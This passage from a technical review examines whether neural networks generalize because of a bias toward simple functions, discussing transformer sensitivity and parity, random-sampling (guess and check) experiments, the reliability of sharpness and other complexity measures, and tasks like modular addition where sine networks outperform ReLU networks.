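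Memorization is a more realistic case. In the experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues, VGG-11 trained without a penalty fitted 99.6 percent of the randomized labels. A penalty could therefore prevent much memorization, but a reward would have had almost no effect by this route because there was so little left to memorize.

In one effective-degree experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to predict the label. An ordinary network and one trained with a penalty for complexity both reached about 99.9 percent accuracy. Both fell to about 48 percent, roughly chance, when the digits no longer matched the label, but randomizing the photographs made no difference. The ordinary network already relied on the digits, which were the simpler half, so the penalty could not increase that reliance. A reward for complexity might have pushed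 the network towards the photographs.

The positive-λ results therefore support the narrower conclusion that, on several image tasks, ordinary training ends at functions that are less smooth than would be best. That fits the idea that simplicity helps, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a network would lose if it were more complex.

### Can complexity and difficulty be separated?

The controls depend on a network being able to find a complex function as easily as a simple one. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that transformers cannot do this for some functions.

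The measure of complexity is average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, averaged over all inputs. On strings of 100 bits, a function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1. The majority function, which returns the more common bit, has sensitivity of about 8, because a single bit matters only when the count is nearly tied. Parity has sensitivity 100, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

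Hahn and Rofin then ask how much the output changes when all the weights shift slightly in a random direction. For a transformer whose outputs are always −1 or 1, they prove that on long enough inputs of length n

average squared change in output ≥ average sensitivity / n − a small term,

however small the shift. The small term shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity the right-hand side is close to 1, which is the squared error of answering 0 every time. A tiny shift in the weights is therefore enough to ruin the answer. For majority, sensitivity grows only with the square root of n, so the bound approaches zero and implies no such fragility.

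A transformer averages over its input, and a single bit has very little influence on the average of a long input. To compute a function like parity, where every bit matters, the transformer has to magnify tiny differences, mainly through layer normalization, and small changes in the weights upset this magnification. Such functions therefore occupy steep, narrow regions of weight space. Random weights rarely land in these regions, and gradient descent has trouble finding them and staying in them.

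The experimental results are consistent with the theory. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity but hardly at all for the less sensitive functions. When a transformer learned parity on 25 bits, its loss dropped suddenly and its sharpness jumped at the same time. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that transformers failed to fit even their training data on parity, and they interpret this failure as an obstacle to optimization.

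Functions this sensitive are inherently hard to reach by training, so a reward for complexity that pushes networks towards them also makes optimization harder. Comparing networks at the same training loss helps, because it excludes those that never reached a complex function. But only some runs succeed, so the networks that remain may be unrepresentative.

The link between sensitivity and learning difficulty is weaker in other cases. Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns very long inputs and gives no useful bound for functions of moderate sensitivity. Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee easy learning either. Altabaa and colleagues could apply the sensitivity theory to nine tasks, and its predictions matched the results on six. Transformers failed to learn the other three, although the theory gave no reason to expect difficulty. Difficulty can therefore have causes other than complexity, and experiments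 need to check for them separately.

A transformer can compute parity in steps by writing down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, so that each step depends on only the previous answer and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness then stayed low even for inputs of around 300 bits, although the final answer was still the parity of the whole string. They also point out that recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, learn parity easily. An experimenter could train transformers and recurrent networks towards the same highly sensitive functions, such as parity. If accuracy on a simple target fell equally in both, the difficulty of optimizing transformers would not explain the drop.

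## Finding networks by random sampling instead of gradient descent

Researchers can avoid the problems of harder optimization and lost trainability by not training the network at all. They draw its weights at random, keep the network if it fits every training example, and draw again if it doesn't. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, call this procedure guess and check. It samples from the prior over functions, restricted to the functions that fit. If the resulting networks do well on new data, the architecture and the distribution of random weights are responsible, because no optimizer influenced which solutions were found.

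Chiang and colleagues used the procedure to test what they call the volume hypothesis, the idea that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill much more of the space of possible weights than those that generalize badly. If so, an optimizer could find good solutions simply because they are common.

### Why the training sets are tiny

Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 for LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs using 2 to 32 training examples.

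Random sampling takes too much computation to use with larger training sets. A function that labels inputs by coin flips matches n two-class labels with probability 2^(−n), so finding a match takes about 65,000 tries on average for 16 examples and about 4 billion for 32.

Networks need fewer tries if their prior suits the labels. Among random networks that fit the first n examples, the share that also gets the next one right is, on average, their accuracy on new data. Therefore

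P(fits n + 1 examples) = P(fits n examples) × accuracy on new data after n examples.

The better the sampled networks generalize, the more slowly the search grows as examples are added. At 83 percent accuracy, one more example makes the search about 1.2 times as long, compared with twice as long at 50 percent accuracy. The search still grows exponentially, though. If networks got each new example right 90 percent of the time, fitting 600 examples would take more than 10^27 draws.

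### How sampled networks compare with SGD

The sampled networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD, and better than linear models. Chiang and colleagues found that the same LeNet can also fit the training set while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so the architecture did not force this result. Random sampling rarely produces networks that fail in this way.

However, the two methods matched only when Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training losses. To do this, they rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size, recomputed the loss and grouped the networks into narrow bands of loss. Without the bands, SGD did much better because most of the sampled networks had higher losses.

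Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its networks averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images, against 82.8 percent for guess and check. With a standard, smaller scale of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change the predicted class.

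Large starting weights produce large outputs, so SGD nearly stops as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The original comparison therefore pitted random networks against networks that SGD had barely improved after they first fitted the data.

The prior still accounts for much of SGD's accuracy above chance. Sampled networks scored about 33 percentage points above a coin flip, compared with 46 for properly initialized SGD, but they made more than four times as many errors. The prior alone evidently predicts what SGD finds less well on images than it did on seven-bit strings.

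Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted every training example, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. SGD's solutions also had larger margins, so the boundary between the classes was farther from the images. SGD may therefore add its own bias towards smoother functions to the architecture's bias. If so, SGD's higher test accuracy would not be evidence against simplicity as an explanation.

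### Larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues extended the comparison to ten classes and up to 600 examples with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The algorithm moves randomly through possible weight settings and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. How strongly it must steer away from each combination to visit all of them equally often shows how many weight settings produce that combination. To make this feasible, they restricted every weight to −1 or 1.

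The table gives test accuracy on MNIST for the simplest of the three networks. Each figure for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among weights that fit the training set. Full-batch gradient descent uses every training example at each step.

| Training examples | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
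| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead shrank from 27.4 to 6.7 points. It also shrank for the other two networks as the training set grew from 30 to 600 examples, and for all three on a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Pakman and colleagues argue that this shrinking lead reconciles the results of Peleg and Hein with those of *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), which used larger training sets and found that typical low-loss networks generally did better than those trained with SGD.

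The evidence for convergence is weaker when we compare errors instead of percentage points of accuracy. The sampled networks in the table made 1.6 times as many errors as SGD with 30 examples and 1.4 times as many with 600. Relative to full-batch gradient descent, the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. Accuracy gaps tend to narrow as all methods approach 100 percent, so a shrinking gap doesn't by itself show that the optimizer matters less.

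### Width and depth

Guess and check can measure how an architecture's width or depth affects its prior, without involving an optimizer. Peleg and Hein did this for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. Widening the networks made SGD's solutions more accurate but had little effect on the accuracy of guess and check, or on the probability that random weights fit the training set. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. This agrees with Teney and colleagues' finding that width does not affect the complexity of random networks.

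Adding layers reduced the accuracy of guess and check, while SGD's accuracy either fell or stayed level. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to the architecture. They also found that random weights fitted the training set less often in deeper networks, and they interpret this as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions.

The opposite explanation is also possible. A function that gives every input the same label is the simplest possible function, but it never fits a training set that contains both classes. Peleg and Hein mention that random networks can tend towards constant predictions. Teney and colleagues found that random, fully connected ReLU networks stay simple as depth increases. An experimenter would have to measure the complexity of the sampled functions to decide between the explanations.

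*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check can do better with more depth and worse with more width. The paper studies matrix factorization, where the learner reconstructs a hidden matrix (a table of numbers) from a few weighted sums of its entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product of d weight matrices of width k, sometimes with an activation function between them. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of a few patterns. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same pattern.

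The first theorem covers linear networks and activation functions such as tanh. As the width k grows, networks that fit the measurements end up predicting other sums no better than random networks chosen without looking at the data. If the weights come from a bell curve, the advantage of fitting the measurements shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. This happens because each entry of a wide product adds up many random terms, so the entries become more like independent random numbers, and measuring some sums helps less in predicting the others. Gradient descent from small random weights, however, has been proven to recover the hidden matrix in the two-layer linear case, given suitable measurements.

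The second theorem covers deep linear networks with normalized weights, where the hidden matrix that the learner is trying to find has rank one. As the depth d grows, the probability that a network found by guess and check fails to generalize falls at least as fast as 1/d. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If every layer stretched one direction twice as much as another, the first would be stretched about a thousand times as much after ten layers. The product of many random matrices is therefore close to rank one, like the hidden matrix.

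Alexander and colleagues saw both effects in experiments with 15 measurements of a five-by-five matrix, and also with a variant of ReLU that their theorems do not cover.

If we measure complexity by rank, depth gives this learner a simple prior and width a complex one, and accuracy changes with the prior even though no optimizer is involved. But the second theorem assumes a target of rank one, so we can't conclude from it that the same preference would help with a more complex target. The wide prior also has the same drawback as the chaotic tanh networks, since it removes any useful preference instead of favouring a particular kind of complex matrix.

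### A guarantee for random ReLU networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random ReLU networks can generalize when a smaller network computes the target. Suppose the sampled network has width W and depth D, and a network of width w and depth d would be enough. If we draw uniformly from all the bounded weights that fit n examples, then with high probability the error rate is at most about

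w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The reason is that a small network fits inside a large one in a great many ways, as a rough count shows:

1. Choose w units in each layer of the large network to do the small network's work. Any extra layers pass the values along unchanged.
2. The weights leading into these units must be nearly right, and those from spare units must be close to zero. This constrains about wW weights per layer, or wWD in total.
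3. The weights leading into the spare units can take almost any value, because the spare units barely affect the output.
4. If each constrained weight has to be right to b bits, random weights compute the target with a probability of at least roughly 2^(−bwWD).
5. The Occam bound for arbitrary codes turns this probability into an error rate of about bwWD/n. Small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so b increases with d.

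For example, a network with W = 1,000 and D = 10 has roughly ten million weights, but a target that needs a width of only 5 constrains about 50,000 of them. The guarantee therefore depends on a much smaller number than the size of the network. It is still useful only with far more than 50,000 examples, so it cannot explain why guess and check works with 16 images. It also weakens as W grows, so it doesn't conflict with the first theorem of Alexander and colleagues.

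Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets with some wrong labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error rate of a sufficiently deep network is at most about Wε, again leaving out constants and logarithms. At a width of 1,000, this bound is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network to fit the wrong labels.

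In this theorem, a target is simple if a small ReLU network can compute it, so the architecture defines simplicity. The guarantee depends on the target's prior probability, not its simplicity, as with the Occam bound for arbitrary codes.

### Simplicity or another useful preference

Teney and colleagues provide a control for the original experiment. They got similar results with guess and check using a squared-error loss, but not when they replaced the architecture with their sine network, which has no preferred frequency. So networks that fit the training data by chance generalize well only if the architecture's prior favours suitable functions.

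The control doesn't show that those functions have to be simple, because the sine network has no bias that links one input to another. A more informative control would be an architecture strongly biased towards a particular high-frequency pattern. If guess and check then generalized well on targets with that pattern and badly on smooth ones, that would show that the match between prior and target matters, and that simplicity helps only when the target is simple.

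Pakman and colleagues object that volume is not a fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the target, so saying that good solutions fill most of the volume comes close to restating that random solutions generalize well. They regard simplicity bias as the underlying cause, since researchers can define it without reference to test data. Their argument is reasonable, but their experiments measured the accuracy of the sampled functions, not their complexity.

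Sampling would also provide a cleaner way to raise complexity. An experimenter could keep only the random networks that fit the training data and compute functions above a chosen level of complexity, then raise that level step by step. The architecture and the distribution of random weights would stay the same, and there would be no training to disrupt. Repeating this with several architectures would allow a comparison between equally complex functions, which was not possible in the seven-bit experiments. The same difficulty would remain, however, because architectures with a strong simplicity bias almost never produce complex functions.

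Chiang and colleagues' loss bands are a step in this direction. Among sampled networks that all fitted the training set, those with a lower rescaled loss did better on new images. But the choice of measure matters here too. At a fixed loss, wider sampled networks seemed to generalize better under the original rescaling, but worse when Peleg and Hein instead divided the outputs by how steeply they change with the input.

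Guess and check cannot scale to networks of practical size, but researchers can estimate the volume in parameter space around an existing network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that overfit networks, which generalize badly, occupy smaller volumes, and that the volume shrinks as a language model trains. These results fit the volume hypothesis and extend the evidence to larger networks. However, the method starts from trained networks, so an optimizer has already influenced which solutions it measures.

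## Whether complexity measures track generalization across trained networks

The random-sampling experiments gave opposite answers about wide networks, depending on how the researchers rescaled the loss. Experiments that push networks towards complexity have a similar weakness, because researchers have to choose how to measure complexity. If their measure doesn't track generalization across ordinary trained networks, an experiment that raises it reveals little about whether simplicity helps.

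### What the measures count

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv compressed length | Number of distinct pieces the compressor finds in the list of outputs | How close the inputs are to one another, beyond their order in the list |
| Fourier average | Σ k·aₖ / Σ aₖ, where aₖ is the strength of frequency k | How the strength is spread around the average |
| Total variation | Average of Σ \|f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ)\| over paths between training examples | The number of swings, as opposed to their total height |
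| Weight norm | √(Σ w²) | The function that the weights compute |
| Sharpness | Average of L(w + δ) − L(w) over small random shifts δ | How the outputs vary with the inputs |

A Lempel-Ziv compressor reads a function's outputs from left to right, repeatedly cutting off the shortest piece that differs from all earlier pieces. Sixteen zeros contain five distinct pieces, and the string 0110100011100101 contains eight. Teney and colleagues used this count to measure complexity in *Neural Redshift*. The count can change when the inputs are listed in a different order, even though the function stays the same.

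The Fourier average can give different functions the same score. A pure wave of frequency 3 scores 3, and so does a function with three quarters of its strength at frequency 1 and a quarter at frequency 9. The calculation also needs outputs on a regular grid of inputs, which are impossible to collect for images with thousands of pixels.

Total variation is measured along straight lines between pairs of training examples, so it doesn't need the grid. In their later work on activation functions, Teney and colleagues used 200 pairs with different labels and 100 points per line. They first subtracted the linear interpolation between the function's values at the two ends, so a linear function scores zero. Total variation adds up the heights of the swings, so one swing of height 1 counts as much as ten swings of height 0.1.

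Input sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, is closely related. Average sensitivity on bit strings and geometric complexity are both versions of it.

### One function, many scores

Weight norm and sharpness are properties of a network's weights, and different weights can compute the same function. If c is positive, multiplying a ReLU unit's input by c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by c and dividing the second layer by c therefore leaves every output unchanged.

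Suppose a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·max(0, wx), is trained on one example with input 1 and label 1. For positive w, the squared-error loss is (vw − 1)²/2. When the network fits the example, the largest curvature of this loss is w² + v², which is the squared weight norm.

| c | w | v | Output for input 1 | Squared norm | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
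| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 100.01 |

Both scores rise 50-fold while the network keeps making the same predictions. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection to sharpness in 2017.

Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by shifting each weight in proportion to its size. If w grows by 1 percent and v by 2 percent, their product grows by about 3 percent whatever the value of c. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that this correction also works for standard image networks and transformers.

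However, even adaptive sharpness depends on the scale of the outputs. In a two-class task, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. Doubling the output raises a p of 0.99 to about 0.9999, which cuts the curvature almost 100-fold. Shifts in proportion to the output also double, which multiplies their effect on the loss by four because the effect grows with the square of the shift. The adaptive sharpness therefore falls about 24-fold, although no predicted class has changed. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a version that first divides the outputs by their spread, which removes this effect.

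### Sharpness and test error

Researchers treat sharpness as a complexity measure because flatter solutions should have a shorter description length. If the loss barely changes when the weights shift, a few digits per weight are enough to describe the network. Flat solutions should then generalize because they are simple.

Early studies suggested that some complexity measures do track generalization. Keskar and colleagues (2016) found that the accuracy lost by training with large batches was associated with greater sharpness. Jiang and colleagues (2019) compared many convolutional networks trained with different settings on CIFAR-10 and photos of house numbers, and also found that sharpness correlated strongly with worse generalization. But quantities like the VC dimension usually correlated in the wrong direction, with higher values accompanying better generalization.

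Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) objected that this way of comparing measures could hide failures, and argued for testing whether a measure still predicts generalization when conditions change. For example, suppose a measure has a rank correlation of 0.8 with test error in nine settings and −0.8 in a tenth. The average, 0.64, is fairly high, but anyone who used the measure to choose networks in the tenth setting would tend to pick those with higher test error.

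Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the comparison to larger and newer networks. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the sharper one had the higher test error. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs where it did minus the share where it didn't, so it runs from −1 to 1. They didn't find a high correlation, or even evidence that the flattest networks generalize well.

For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 percent, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Among 72 CLIP networks, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet (trained further from existing weights), the flatter ones did consistently worse on three out-of-distribution test sets.

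The learning rate probably explains much of the pattern in the CLIP networks. High learning rates tend to produce flatter solutions. They can help when training starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning they overwrite features learned from the much larger original dataset, which work better on unfamiliar images. Sharpness may therefore correlate with generalization only because the learning rate affects both, and the direction of the correlation depends on whether a high learning rate helps or hurts generalization.

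A comparison of 50 BERT networks removes this common cause, because the networks differed only in their random seeds. Their errors on one out-of-distribution test varied widely, from 45 to 95 percent, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

Many of these networks did not fit their training data completely, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1 percent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was weak or negative, at 0.30 and −0.36 in two of the comparisons. For the transformers, the correlation was −0.68 with one version of the sharpness measure.

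They also give a simple model in which the right version of sharpness depends on the target. The model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, and each weight is the product of two adjustable numbers. When the shifts to these numbers are suitably scaled, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the weights' absolute values, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value.

| Weights | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
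|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The first solution is flatter by the average-case version, which is useful if the target depends on few inputs, while the second is flatter by the worst-case version, which is useful if the target depends on many. Even on a task that suited the average-case version, its rank correlation with test error was only about 0.8, so it ordered roughly one pair of networks in ten wrongly.

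### Sharper networks that generalize better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that the task may require that complexity. Their clearest example uses points on two rings, one inside the other. They moved the rings closer together and trained small networks from 100 random starts at each spacing. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed.

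ResNet-18s were trained on CIFAR-10 from matching random starts with different forms of regularization. One was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each step from the worst nearby setting of the weights and was meant to find flat solutions. The table shows two measures that should not change when weights are rescaled between layers. The Fisher-Rao norm depends on how the loss responds when all the weights are scaled up together. Relative flatness depends on the curvature of the loss in the last layer, and despite the name, a higher value means a sharper solution.

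| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 100% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 98% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks had the lowest test accuracy, and the most accurate were more than a hundred times as sharp on both measures. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that flatter networks generalize better.

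This result is weaker evidence that the accurate networks computed more complex functions. The networks trained with augmentation did not fit every training image, so their training loss was probably higher. As the two-class calculation shows, sharpness can drop greatly just because a network becomes very confident on its training data. Some of the hundredfold difference may therefore reflect differences in confidence. The rows with full training accuracy show the same pattern, but sharpness differs only about two- to fourfold.

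There are also exceptions. On CIFAR-100, the networks with weight decay were less accurate than the unregularized networks, which were flatter. On CIFAR-10, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a very strong setting of SAM gave the highest Fisher-Rao norm of any strength they tried and a test accuracy of only 62.9 percent. A very weak setting gave networks that were flatter and slightly more accurate than the unregularized ones.

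In another of their experiments, two measures of sharpness rose by very different amounts. They replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained networks until they fitted every label. Going from no random labels to all random labels raised the Fisher-Rao norm from 0.03 to 283, about 9,000-fold, but raised relative flatness only from 34 to 47, a factor of 1.4.

The likely reason is that Mason-Williams and colleagues computed both measures on the original images with their correct labels. A network that has memorized random labels disagrees with most of the correct ones, which produces large gradients and so a large Fisher-Rao norm. Relative flatness uses the curvature in the last layer, which for the usual classification loss depends on the predicted probabilities and not on the correct label. An experimenter who used only the Fisher-Rao norm would therefore report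 an enormous rise in complexity, when much of that rise could be disagreement with the correct labels rather than complexity.

### Measures of the function

Measuring the outputs directly avoids the rescaling problem. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* reports that effective degree, the measure behind the penalty described earlier, predicts generalization better than sharpness does. Among ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay, effective degree had the strongest correlation with the generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). Among CLIP networks fine-tuned on blended images, effective degree correlated positively with the gap, while sharpness and weight norm correlated negatively.

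Effective degree also tracked the change from memorization to generalization within a single training run. A small transformer learned division modulo 97 from 30 percent of the cases. It first memorized them and only much later began to answer new cases correctly, a delay known as grokking. Effective degree rose during memorization, peaked around the time the network began to generalize, and then fell, while the weight norm kept rising.

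These correlations are promising but have limits. The researchers report the best result among several versions of effective degree, although they also chose the best of several settings for sharpness. The learning rate varied 100-fold among the ResNets and could have caused the differences in both effective degree and the gap. The gap is also an imperfect measure of generalization. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments, the very strong SAM setting left a gap of only 1.6 points because training accuracy had fallen almost as low as test accuracy.

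When the researchers computed effective degree on paths between images of random pixels, it still correlated with the generalization gap, only slightly less strongly. But penalizing this version during training did not improve accuracy, as described earlier. It therefore seems easier to find a measure that predicts generalization than one that improves generalization when changed.

Effective degree also depends on the scale of the outputs. In a test on known polynomials, degree-one functions had an effective degree of 0.72 and degree-two functions had 1.17. Doubling the outputs of the degree-one functions raised their score to 1.34, which made them look more complex than the degree-two functions. Dividing by the sum of the coefficients corrects this, giving about 0.3 for the degree-one functions at either scale and 0.8 for the degree-two functions.

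In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) make the same criticism of total variation, which doesn't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. They propose splitting images into coarse and fine detail and measuring how strongly the output responds to each. A function counts as simple if its ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity is high.

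They tested the ratio on CLIP networks after replacing the ReLUs with a smoother activation function. β controls the smoothness, and β = 1 is the ordinary ReLU. The table shows a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The last column is for images whose pixels were altered slightly to cause errors.

| β | Score based on total variation | Coarse-to-fine ratio | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
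| 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 2.01 | 96.2% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.24 | 96.4% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 26.6% |

The score based on total variation hardly changed, while the ratio rose by half. Chang and colleagues explain that total variation depends mostly on the response to coarse detail, while smoothing mainly reduced the response to fine detail. The ratio also rose in a larger ResNet, but it first dipped.

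Networks that were simpler by the coarse-to-fine ratio were slightly more accurate on ordinary images and much less accurate under attack. The attack in the table uses the network's gradients, which smoothing also changes, but an attack that doesn't use gradients also succeeded more often at β = 0.7 than at β = 1. The β that gave the best accuracy on ordinary images differed between datasets.

### What this does to the interventions

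An experimenter checking whether smoothing changed complexity would have concluded that it did using the coarse-to-fine ratio, but not using total variation. The experiments described so far measured complexity in different ways, including compressed length, the share of inputs near a class boundary and the trace of the Fisher matrix, so they may not all have raised the same property. Some of the evidence also becomes weaker, such as the larger weight norms that Liu and colleagues found after training on random labels.

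In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues found that Fourier, polynomial and compression measures of complexity rose and fell together across networks with random weights. This is limited evidence that the measures agree on trained networks. The functions that random networks compute tend to be irregular everywhere or nowhere, but training can produce irregularities in particular places, and the measures can then disagree.

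For example, a list of 1,000 outputs that are all 0 except for a single 1 in the middle has a Fourier average of about 250, roughly the same as for 1,000 coin flips, because an isolated spike contains every frequency equally. Its total variation is 2, compared with about 500 for the coin flips. A network that has memorized one mislabelled example could produce outputs like these, which would count as complex by the Fourier average but simple by total variation.

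In the later work by Teney and colleagues, total variation and the Fourier measure did agree closely across a set of trained networks. But these were tanh networks trained on one table of electricity data, and the researchers varied them by changing the multiplier inside the activation function. When one setting causes all the differences between networks, several measures can track it even if they would give conflicting results for other changes.

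The house-number networks mentioned earlier show that networks with the same total variation can differ in accuracy when their complexity comes from different sources. Teney and colleagues trained them to output the digit in each photograph as a single number, then rounded that number to the nearest digit. The networks without ReLU used an activation function that had been separately optimized, point by point, to improve accuracy on held-out images.

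The researchers did not design the comparison to match the two groups of networks in respects other than total variation, and it doesn't show how else the groups differed. The plotted networks had different settings and trained for different numbers of steps, so some of the accuracy difference could come from how well they fitted the training data.

Reaching the same score by several routes, as suggested earlier, would test whether a measure is good enough for an intervention experiment:

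1. Choose one target and one training set, and raise the measure by several routes, such as larger starting weights in a tanh network, a random-label start and a reward for complexity.
2. Keep the networks that reach the same training loss, and group those with nearly equal scores.
3. Within each group, compare the differences in test accuracy between routes with the differences between repeated runs of the same route.
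4. Repeat the analysis on the same networks with other measures.

Suppose three training methods produce networks with the same complexity score, and repeated runs of each method differ by about one point in accuracy. If the methods reach 80, 79 and 81 percent accuracy, the score may be all that matters. If they reach 80, 65 and 78 percent, something else about the second method lowers its accuracy by about 14 points.

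Even if all these ways of pushing networks towards complexity made them generalize worse, this would not prove that complexity is the cause, because they might share another effect that worsens generalization. Repeating the test on a complex target would be a stricter check, because the most accurate networks should then no longer be the ones with the lowest complexity scores.

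## Tasks on which a preference for complex functions raises accuracy

If simplicity itself makes networks generalize, pushing them towards complexity should never raise accuracy on any task, so one clear counterexample would refute the claim. As with the complexity penalties, harder optimization can't easily explain a rise in accuracy. But accuracy could rise because the change makes the training data easier to fit.

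The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a preference for complex functions raises accuracy on some targets, but nearly all possible targets have no pattern. The important counterexamples are tasks with a pattern that some network can learn, especially those with practical uses.

### Modular arithmetic

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues gave networks lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The task was to predict whether the remainder, when the sum of the list is divided by M, falls in roughly the lower half of its possible range. As the sum rises, the correct answer switches every M/2 steps on average, so a smaller M gives a higher-frequency target. The researchers used M = 10, 7 and 4.

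ReLU networks generalized only on the easiest version of the task, although they could fit the training examples perfectly on the two harder ones. The researchers then tried tanh, sine and bell-shaped activation functions with the multiplier that makes random networks more complex. Some of these networks learned all three versions when the multiplier suited the task. With the bell-shaped function, the best multiplier grew each time the target's frequency increased.

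A mismatch in complexity should produce this pattern. If a large multiplier simply made training work better, it should also help on the easy version.

However, every network trained for only 3,000 steps. Grokking, or delayed generalization, is common on modular arithmetic, so some of the ReLU networks might have succeeded with more time. A larger multiplier also makes the weights move faster under the Adam optimizer, so networks with larger multipliers got further through training in the same number of steps. Training the ReLU networks for longer, and at higher learning rates, would test both possibilities.

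### Complex for ReLU, simple for sine

Whether modular arithmetic is complex depends on the network. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, study the task of adding m numbers and giving the remainder after division by p. They prove that a network with only two sine units can do this without error. One way to build such a network is as follows:

1. Turn each number s into the angle 2πs/p, so that p steps make a full circle, and add up the angles to get a total θ.
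2. Let one unit compute sin θ and the other cos θ, which is a sine shifted by a quarter turn.
3. Give each possible answer ℓ the score cos θ · cos(2πℓ/p) + sin θ · sin(2πℓ/p), which equals cos(θ − 2πℓ/p).
4. Choose the answer with the highest score. The cosine is largest when the two angles coincide, which happens when ℓ is the correct remainder.

A ReLU network of the same kind needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) units, which is 83 units for m = 1,000 numbers and p = 10. In Huang and Li's guarantees, the number of examples needed grows roughly as the network's width times p, for both sine and ReLU networks. The sine network needs fewer examples because it can represent the target with a much smaller width.

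The experimental results match the theory. Sine networks consistently generalized better than ReLU networks with the same architecture, data and training budget. They also stayed almost perfectly accurate on sequences much longer than those in training, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell to chance.

A defender of simplicity could therefore accept these results and argue that modular addition is a simple target. Mingard and colleagues give a related example, a function whose outputs alternate 0101 and so on, which switches as often as possible but has a low compressed length. The modular addition results therefore count against the claim that low frequency itself helps, but don't rule out the claim that short descriptions help. However, if any target counts as simple once someone finds an architecture that represents it compactly, the claim that networks generalize because they prefer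 simple functions no longer specifies which functions are simple.

A preference for simplicity can also be a disadvantage on parity, which is modular addition with p = 2. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on sparse parity, where only a few of the input bits matter. In that work, transformers have such a strong simplicity bias that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

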